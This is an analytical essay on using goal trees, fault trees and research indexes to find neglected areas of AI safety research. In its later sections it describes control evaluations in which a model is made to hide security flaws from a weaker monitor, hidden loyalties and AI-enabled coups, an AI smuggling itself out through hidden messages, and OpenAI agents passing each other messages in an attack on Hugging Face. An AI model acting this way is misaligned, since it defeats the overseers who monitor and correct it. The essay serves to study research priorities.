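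Type 1 is the most interesting branch because it began as something like a residual one. Types 2 to 6 assume an identifiable group of creators, and Critch and Russell describe type 1 as a hedge in case those types are not exhaustive. They then show what such a harm might look like with a story about a "production web", in which competition leads companies to automate their management and trade mainly with other automated companies. Mining, construction, transport and manufacturing firms eventually supply one another without needing people. By the time people realise that the system is using up farmland and drinking water, they depend on it too much to stop it easily.

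They use this story to derive proposals, such as an institution that can monitor how algorithms interact across the world economy and judge whether people could still shut them down. The yes-or-no question created a branch that includes the production web, but the proposals came from the story. So a residual branch can lead to methods if someone describes a particular case inside it.

The tree probably did not reveal a new risk. Critch and Russell say that it "surfaces" risks from unexpected interactions between many AI systems and from deliberate misuse, but Critch and Krueger had already written about systems with many owners in 2020, the stock market crash happened in 2010, and people had long worried about misuse. The tree contributed by placing these risks beside misalignment and connecting them with people who might be accountable.

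It may have helped more with interventions. Under type 2, Critch and Russell argue that an AI should behave differently depending on how many copies of it are running. If one chatbot suggests lunch in Central Park, somebody gets a pleasant walk, but a million copies giving the same advice would overcrowd the park. Testing a single copy would not reveal this problem. They don't say whether the category led them to the idea or whether they already had the idea and placed it there.

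Critch used the method again in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), this time with a narrower root, the killing of all or almost all humans. The first branch covers unintended killing, and the other four cover intentional killing by states, institutions, individuals and AI. The AI branch treats machine intentions separately, which the 2023 tree did not. The institutions branch includes a robotics company that releases a disease after vaccinating its own staff, a clear case of harm that a developer intends.

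Critch and Tsimerman count an event as intentional even if the killers meant to kill only some people and the killing spread. In Critch and Russell's tree, however, unexpected scale matters more than the original intent, as the earlier example of the bank robbers shows. Both trees are exhaustive, but an analyst using them would focus on different parts of a similar event.

The five branches cover every way of killing humanity, but Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates. Blocking all five would therefore be necessary for human survival but not enough to guarantee it, which is why a check for coverage has to begin with the exact wording of the root.

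### Fault trees

Critch and Russell borrowed their approach from *fault tree analysis*, which engineers use to trace how a system could fail. The analyst puts an unwanted event at the top and asks what could cause it, then what could cause each cause. An OR gate means any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur.

A fault tree is an upside-down version of a tree that starts from a goal. If *G* means "ground water comes in" and *P* means "the pipes leak", the cellar gets wet if *G* ∨ *P*. It stays dry if:

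¬(*G* ∨ *P*) ⇔ ¬*G* ∧ ¬*P*

An OR gate for failure thus becomes an AND split for prevention, and an AND gate becomes an OR split. In Forethought's story, the coup requires someone to build a secret loyalty into the system, testers to miss it and the armed forces to deploy the system. These conditions form an AND gate, so preventing any one of them would stop that coup. A fault tree can therefore suggest where to look for methods, such as controls on who can alter training, better tests for loyalties, or limits on autonomous weapons.

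Fault trees have long been used in other fields. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) reports that the nuclear industry took up probabilistic risk assessment, which uses fault trees, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then published the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981). NASA relied on other, qualitative methods and came to appreciate fault trees only after it lost the space shuttle *Challenger*.

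Critch and Russell describe fault tree analysis as a way for engineers to make sure they have covered all possible failures. NASA's handbook, however, says that a fault tree contains only faults that contribute to its top event, and that even these "are not exhaustive", because the analyst includes only those that seem realistic. Critch and Russell's description fits trees in which every branch tests whether some condition holds or not, because logic then guarantees coverage. When the analyst instead lists particular causes, as in NASA's description, coverage depends on what the analyst can think of.

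Unlisted causes are a serious problem for new technology. An analyst who had read only the story about the project head might list "a leader builds in a secret loyalty" as the only cause. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a hacker could impersonate a trusted person or secretly alter the training code. Adding "or someone else does" would cover the missing causes, but the company would not learn from it that it should strengthen its computer security.

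Comparing the tree with existing lists of risks can catch some omissions. *The AI risk repository* (2024) is a review that brings together taxonomies of AI risk, including Critch and Russell's. Someone with a new tree could try to place risks from such a collection under its branches, and any that don't fit would reveal a gap.

### Listing every combination

*Morphological analysis*, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed, starts from the choices in a design rather than from known risks. The analyst lists the main choices and the options for each, then considers every combination. The eight-case test is a very small example, with three choices and two options each. The aim is to find combinations that people would miss if they started from familiar ones.

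The number of combinations soon becomes too large to check one by one. Suppose an analyst describes an AI system by five features: who instructs it, what it can reach, who checks its work, where it runs and how long it runs without a break. If each feature has four options, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 171 hours, or more than four working weeks. A sixth feature with four options would raise the number of combinations to 4,096.

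The analyst can save time by first ruling out pairs of options that can't occur together. Five choices with four options each form ten pairs of choices, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of options, so there are only 160 pairs of options to check. If a system can't both run without any outside connection and send payments to other companies, the analyst can eliminate 4³ = 64 full combinations at once. The analyst still has to examine the remaining combinations, and may miss a real danger among the 64 eliminated if they judged the pair hastily.

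A large grid can also look more complete than it is. All 1,024 combinations above leave out whether the developer intends harm, because that isn't one of the five choices, and adding more options to those choices would not fix this.

Small grids are often more useful. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* classifies an AI's hidden motives by whether someone inserted them deliberately or they emerged by accident in training, and by whether they are loyalties to a particular person or organisation. Of the four combinations, accidental loyalty is the easiest to overlook, because "loyalty" suggests that somebody arranged it.

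Kwon and colleagues mention a publicly available model that regularly looked up one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. A developer could produce behaviour like this deliberately or by accident. DeepMind's definition of misalignment could cover the accidental version if it caused harm, but not the intended one, even if the two models gave identical answers.

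## Interpreting an unfilled branch

A branch is unfilled if the tree lists no method, or no active work, under it. This can happen for several reasons that look the same in the tree, so someone looking for neglected research can't assume that nobody has thought of the problem. Suppose a plumber draws a tree for keeping a cellar dry and writes nothing under "stop vapour from condensing". He may never have thought about vapour, he may have listed only the jobs that plumbers do, or he may have decided that dehumidifiers cost too much to run.

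### Six explanations and how to check them

| Why the branch is unfilled | Check |
|---|---|
| The problem is outside the author's remit | Read what the author set out to cover, then look for a tree with a wider scope |
| The work exists under another name | Describe the problem without the field's jargon and ask specialists in neighbouring fields whether they recognise it |
| The division created a problem that nobody needs to solve | Look for a way to reach the goal above the branch without it, or divide that goal differently and see whether the branch reappears |
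| People judged it unpromising | Find someone who considered or abandoned it, and ask whether their reason still holds |
| No solution is possible | Look for a proof, and note what it assumes |
| Nobody has thought of it | Write down a concrete case and a result that would count as progress, and ask people who should know whether either is familiar |

It makes sense to start with the quickest checks, since reading an author's statement of scope takes minutes, while settling whether a problem has a solution can take years. Nobody can directly confirm that a problem has never occurred to anyone, so a reader can reach that explanation only by ruling out the others. The concrete case matters because a residual branch such as "stop water from any other source" may always be unfilled, and nobody can start work on it as it stands.

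A keyword search is a poor way to find work that goes by another name. For example, a search for DeepMind's term "safe interruptibility" could easily have missed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's related work on "error-tolerant design".

Turner's criticism of outer and inner alignment shows how a division can create an unnecessary problem. A tree with a branch for writing an objective that is safe to optimise without limit would have a large gap there. But developers would not need to fill that gap if they could train an AI to care about diamonds without such an objective, as Turner hopes. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a very capable system, so the conclusion that the branch is unnecessary is only provisional.

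A proof of impossibility usually changes a branch instead of closing it. For example, a system can't infer both a person's preferences and their mistakes from behaviour alone. A weak chess player who keeps losing queens may behave just like someone who wants to lose them. The branch "infer preferences from behaviour alone" will therefore stay unfilled, but people can work on a different branch, "find reasonable assumptions about human mistakes".

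### What an index of research can show

Several of these checks require a list of what researchers are already doing. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is a detailed list with about 800 links. It covers the year to 30 November 2025, and its team spent only about two hours on each entry.

The review is organised as a tree. Its main sections are AI companies, black-box safety (understanding and controlling a model's behaviour), white-box safety (examining its internals), safety by construction, getting AI to solve the problem, theory, work on many people or AI systems, and evaluations. These sections contain about 70 *research agendas*. Arb Research groups work into one agenda when the methods or aims are similar, or when the same people lead it.

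The same work can appear in several places, because one agenda may involve many organisations and one organisation may work on many agendas. For example, a DeepMind paper on making models less prone to flattery and jailbreaks appears under both DeepMind and post-training. This helps readers who look in only one place, but anyone who adds up the entries will count some work twice.

The table gives Arb Research's figures for some crowded and thin agendas.

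| Agenda | What researchers do | Papers and posts | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust a model's training to improve its outputs | 18 | Over 500 |
| Red-teaming | Attack current models to see how they fail | 57 | Over 100 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out which parts of a network do what | 33 | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Break a network's activity into understandable features | 44 | 50–100 |
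| Control | Get useful work from a model that may be trying to cause harm | 22 | 5–50 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Prove what training achieves with enough resources | 4 | 5–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Develop a mathematical theory of agents and their alignment | 6 | 3 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | Study how the brain produces social and moral instincts | 6 | 1–5 |
| Scientist AI | Build a system that models the world but isn't an agent | 2 | 1–10 |

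Counts of people and counts of papers can give opposite impressions of how crowded an area is. Iterative alignment has at least 28 people for each paper or post, while the learning-theoretic agenda has two papers or posts for each person. Most of the people working on iterative alignment belong to company teams that train models, and much of what they learn probably goes into products instead of papers, so these ratios don't measure productivity. Counting only papers would seriously underestimate how crowded iterative alignment is.

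The staff figures are also very rough. The range for control is so wide that control could be one of the smaller agendas in the table or about as large as sparse coding.

An index like this will rarely contain an unfilled branch, because its compilers create an entry when they find work to put in it. Only two entries in the main list, xAI and the Chinese AI companies, have no papers, and both are for organisations. The index shows which agendas have few people working on them, but Arb Research could include an agenda only after somebody had started it.

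### Work that an index is likely to miss

Arb Research looked only at public information and left out misuse, policy, strategy and several other subjects. A branch on any of those subjects could be unfilled simply because it was outside Arb's remit. Within its scope, the team tried to include early work that is hard to describe, but admits that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that people can already write a paper about.

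This bias matters a great deal for finding gaps. Suppose an index includes each relevant piece of work with probability *r*, independently of the others. If *k* pieces of work exist, the chance that the index shows none of them is:

(1 − *r*)ᵏ

If a subject has five published papers and the index includes 70% of such papers, the chance that it misses all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If the subject instead has five informal notes and the index includes only 10% of such notes, the chance is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. These rates are invented, but they show why an empty entry is good evidence of a gap in an established subject but poor evidence in a new one. The index is therefore least reliable for new subjects, which trees are supposed to be most useful for finding.

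Counts also depend on how thoroughly people search. According to the review's *Methodology* page, the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions had about 200, 300 and 800 links. The review team thinks the field is growing by around 20% a year, which would have raised 300 links to only 360, so most of the 2025 increase probably came from a more thorough search. An agenda could look as if it had suddenly become popular when researchers had been working on it all along.

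The team gathered more than 3,000 links and used a language model to filter them and assign them to agendas, but it found systematic omissions and went through the links again by hand. It also searched for "steerability", a term some academics use instead of "alignment". For most of the agendas with no public output that year, it asked people who worked on them whether it had missed anything. It also keeps a "graveyard" of agendas known to be inactive. Someone who finds an unfilled branch could look there for an earlier attempt and then ask the people involved why they stopped.

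The review's top-level division also changed, from control versus understanding in 2024 to black-box versus white-box methods in 2025. A reader comparing the two editions could mistake a reorganised branch for one that researchers had abandoned or newly invented. The team also tried having AI update the categories from the papers, but the results weren't very good.

One part of the review is closer to a search for missing work. For each agenda, the team guesses which problems it would help with if it succeeded, using a list from a researcher known as Davidad. For research on removing dangerous knowledge from models, these problems include a confined AI smuggling itself out through hidden messages. Any problem on the list that no agenda matched would be an unfilled branch. This search would depend on the team's guesses and on how complete the list was, but it would start from problems instead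 of existing papers.

### Two areas that DeepMind left out

In DeepMind's safety paper, Shah and colleagues name two areas that are relevant to misalignment but are not part of their plan. One is *agent foundations*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's study *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) describes as an attempt to formalise concepts such as intelligence, agency and optimisation. The other is the science of deep learning, the study of how neural networks learn and how they will behave in new situations.

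Shah and colleagues considered these areas but left them out. They write that work in such areas is typically not mature enough for them to be confident of its value. They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they concentrate on methods that a developer could quickly add to its existing training process. They would include agent foundations and the science of deep learning if there were enough evidence that these approaches worked, and they recommend both as longer-term research that may prove useful.

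Immaturity can't be the whole explanation, though. Shah and colleagues also call interpretability "quite nascent" and say it has not yet enabled the most important applications they hope for, such as catching a misaligned model that passes its tests. They still give it a prominent place in their plan, probably because researchers can already try it on current models. Probes, for example, can monitor a model using very little compute, even if nobody can be confident in everything they show. Shah and colleagues prefer areas with empirical support or a clear necessity, and there is much less experimental work in agent foundations.

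The scope of DeepMind's plan also explains some of the omission. The plan covers systems trained in roughly the current way, with abilities up to those of the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves new risks from superintelligence for later. Much of agent foundations is about aligning strong superintelligence, so the plan doesn't cover many of the systems this research is meant for.

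Shah and colleagues also partly cover the science of deep learning in their section on robust training, where they ask what data are necessary and sufficient to produce an aligned model. This is a question about how networks generalise. They concentrate on cases that cause failures instead of looking for a general theory, but someone who searched their plan only for "science of deep learning" would miss the connection.

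So DeepMind judged these areas unready for a developer that may have little time. This is a reasonable decision for one company, especially as it encourages others to do the work. But a field may need money to mature, and if every developer waits for better evidence, agent foundations may never have enough researchers to produce it. Arb Research lists ten papers and posts under agent foundations in 2025, and several related theory agendas have at most ten people each. DeepMind's omission therefore gives outside funders a reason to look at a known problem that developers may continue to neglect.

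The judgement should also include the timeline it assumes, so that readers know when to reconsider it. If powerful AI took until 2045, the argument for methods that are ready now would have been much weaker than it seemed in 2025. The tree could mark the branch "not ready, assuming AGI may arrive by 2030".

### A branch that later filled up

One way to test this method is to look at older trees. A 2020 adaptation of Christiano's tree added a branch for delegation involving many people and many AI systems, but its writer found little work to describe there.

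The branch did not stay unfilled. In 2023 Critch and Russell published their taxonomy, which includes a story about automated companies that no longer need people. In 2025 Lewis Hammond and many colleagues published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* through the Cooperative AI Foundation. It distinguishes three ways in which groups of AI systems can fail: they may not coordinate despite sharing a goal, come into conflict, or cooperate when people don't want them to. A tree with a single leaf called "many systems" would hide the difference between preventing cooperation and encouraging it.

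Arb Research's 2025 review gave the subject a main section of its own for the first time, with six agendas:

| Agenda | Papers and posts | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Whose values AI should follow when people disagree | 9 | 5–15 |
| Fitting AI into good human practices and institutions | 8 | 5 |
| Deriving an AI's values from a social contract | 8 | 5–10 |
| Aligning something other than a single agent, such as an institution | 13 | 5–10 |
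| Theory for aligning many AI systems | 12 | 10 |
| Tools for aligning many AI systems | 12 | 10–15 |

The papers and posts add up to 62 and the staff to between 40 and 65, though some may be counted more than once. The section has roughly as many people as sparse coding, a single technique in interpretability. That is still far more than the 2020 writer found, although some of the difference arises because Arb Research searched more thoroughly and grouped related work under a new heading.

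Someone who ran the checks in 2020 would probably have found several explanations for the unfilled branch. Some of the work existed under other names, because economists and game theorists had long studied how multiple parties with different goals behave. Researchers in the theory agenda now adapt game theory to AI. Shah preferred to leave many of the problems to existing institutions, which was a judgement about who should do the work. But there was also a shortage of research on AI systems specifically, so a researcher who treated the branch as an opportunity would have been right.

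The tree deserves little credit for finding the problem, because the branch came from Critch and Krueger's paper. There is also no evidence in this record that the people who later worked on the problem started from a diagram. The tree may have helped some readers notice a shortage that experts already knew about.

Even in 2025, the branch for aligning many systems with many people could look empty in one tree and full in another. Shah and colleagues mention in a footnote that most harms from failures of this kind would be structural risks in their scheme, which DeepMind's plan does not cover. At the end of the same year, Arb Research's tree had dozens of papers and posts on the subject. Someone who looked only at DeepMind's plan could have mistaken a limit on the plan's scope for a gap in the whole field.

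Developers now seem to have less reason to accept that limit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 all belonged to OpenAI, and they passed each other messages and instructions. Interactions among a company's own AI systems can therefore cause problems even when no one else's AI is involved.

### A branch that was never drawn

Christiano's 2019 tree has no main branch for limiting the harm that an already misaligned system can do. Limiting that harm is the entire second line of defence in DeepMind's 2025 paper. Researchers often call this *AI control*, and Arb Research lists work on it at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, UK AISI and the nonprofit Redwood Research.

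Control research assumes that a model may be trying to defeat its safeguards. In a *control evaluation*, a method that Shah and colleagues credit to Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), one team takes over the model and tries to cause harm despite the developer's safeguards. With a coding assistant, for example, the team might make the model hide security flaws in its code, and a weaker but more trustworthy model might check for them. If the attackers keep failing, the developer has some evidence that the safeguards would work even if training had produced a misaligned model. By contrast, the methods under inner alignment in Christiano's tree, such as adversarial training, are meant to prevent misalignment.

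The nearest branch in the 2019 tree is "cope with the impacts of AI". Someone could stretch it to cover a misaligned system, but it was mainly for policy and governance, and an odd place to look for a program that checks code. Christiano drew the tree mainly to place his own research, which partly explains the omission, so he doesn't deserve much blame for it.

The wording of the tree also made the omission easy. "Make AI aligned" is a required part of the goal, so everything beneath it is a way to succeed. There is no place to ask what should happen if alignment fails. A different heading would have created one:

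- Prevent AI from causing severe harm against its operators' wishes (OR)
  - Make the AI aligned
  - Stop a misaligned AI from causing severe harm

Christiano's wording is defensible. He wanted AI to go well, and a misaligned system under constant supervision may be much less useful than an aligned one. Safeguards that work on early systems may also fail on more capable ones. Control could therefore be necessary for a while without permanently replacing alignment. But even a temporary measure needs a place in the tree, or people will overlook the research it requires.

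Nick Bostrom had already discussed ways to confine a dangerous AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and one of Krueger's definitions of alignment allowed that "capability control mechanisms" might make a misaligned system safe. A reader could have found the missing branch by comparing the tree with this older literature, but not by looking only for empty branches in the tree, because the tree didn't include that branch.

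This calls for another check higher up the tree. At each required subproblem, one can ask, "If this failed, what would still prevent the harm?" For "make AI aligned", the answer might be monitoring, isolation or nothing. Fault trees, which start from a failure, lead to the same question.

DeepMind's tree, the newer of the two, has a branch for control, but its paper cites earlier work on the subject. The branch covers an area that others had already begun to develop, so it isn't evidence that drawing the tree led to the discovery of control.

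Both cases are also easy to choose in hindsight. We know about the branch that filled up and the major area with no branch, but few people would notice an unfilled branch from 2019 that turned out to be useless. A fairer test would be to list every unfilled branch from several old trees, have people write down what they think each one means, and check all of them five years later.

### Gaps in what companies publish

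*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* came closer to making such predictions. It sorted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 by approach. It also included approaches that academics and nonprofits were exploring but the companies had barely touched, and considered whether companies had any incentive to adopt them.

The study identified three approaches with few or no company papers and little prospect of many more:

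- *Model organisms of misalignment*, in which researchers deliberately produce a badly behaved model so that they can study it
- *Multi-agent safety*, which deals with groups of interacting AI systems
- *Safety by design*, which looks for kinds of AI that might be fundamentally safer than deep learning

The case for safety by design is that developers currently rely on searching a model for dangerous behaviour and finding none, but no search can cover every situation. Under one alternative, Guaranteed Safe AI, researchers would define safety precisely, prove mathematically which systems meet that definition, and train such systems while keeping the systems' capabilities. The study puts agent foundations in the same category.

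Companies have since turned out to have more reason to do research on model organisms than the study predicted. In work that Shah and colleagues describe, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. All but one succeeded, and the team that failed had no access to the training data. Arb Research's 2025 list for OpenAI includes papers on how training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can lead to other kinds, and its list for Anthropic includes work on models that pretend to be aligned.

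The prediction about safety by design has held up better. For 2025, Arb Research lists five papers and posts on Guaranteed Safe AI and two on Scientist AI. It names ARIA, a British government research agency, among the funders of both. UK AISI's Alignment Project has also funded work on Scientist AI. As predicted, much of the support came from outside the companies. The result for multi-agent safety is in between, since research has grown and Arb Research names DeepMind among the funders, but many of the others are nonprofits.

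These comparisons are rough because the two surveys divide the field differently. For example, Arb Research puts agent foundations under theory, while the 2024 study puts it under safety by design. A reader comparing only the headings would conclude that the category had shrunk.

The study found all three gaps by counting company papers on approaches that other people had already proposed, not by dividing a goal from the top down. These gaps are therefore easier to act on than most unfilled branches, since a funder can find people who already work on the approach. However, this method can't identify approaches that everyone has overlooked. Its evidence of what companies neglect is also incomplete, because a firm that has published nothing on multi-agent safety may still be working on it privately.
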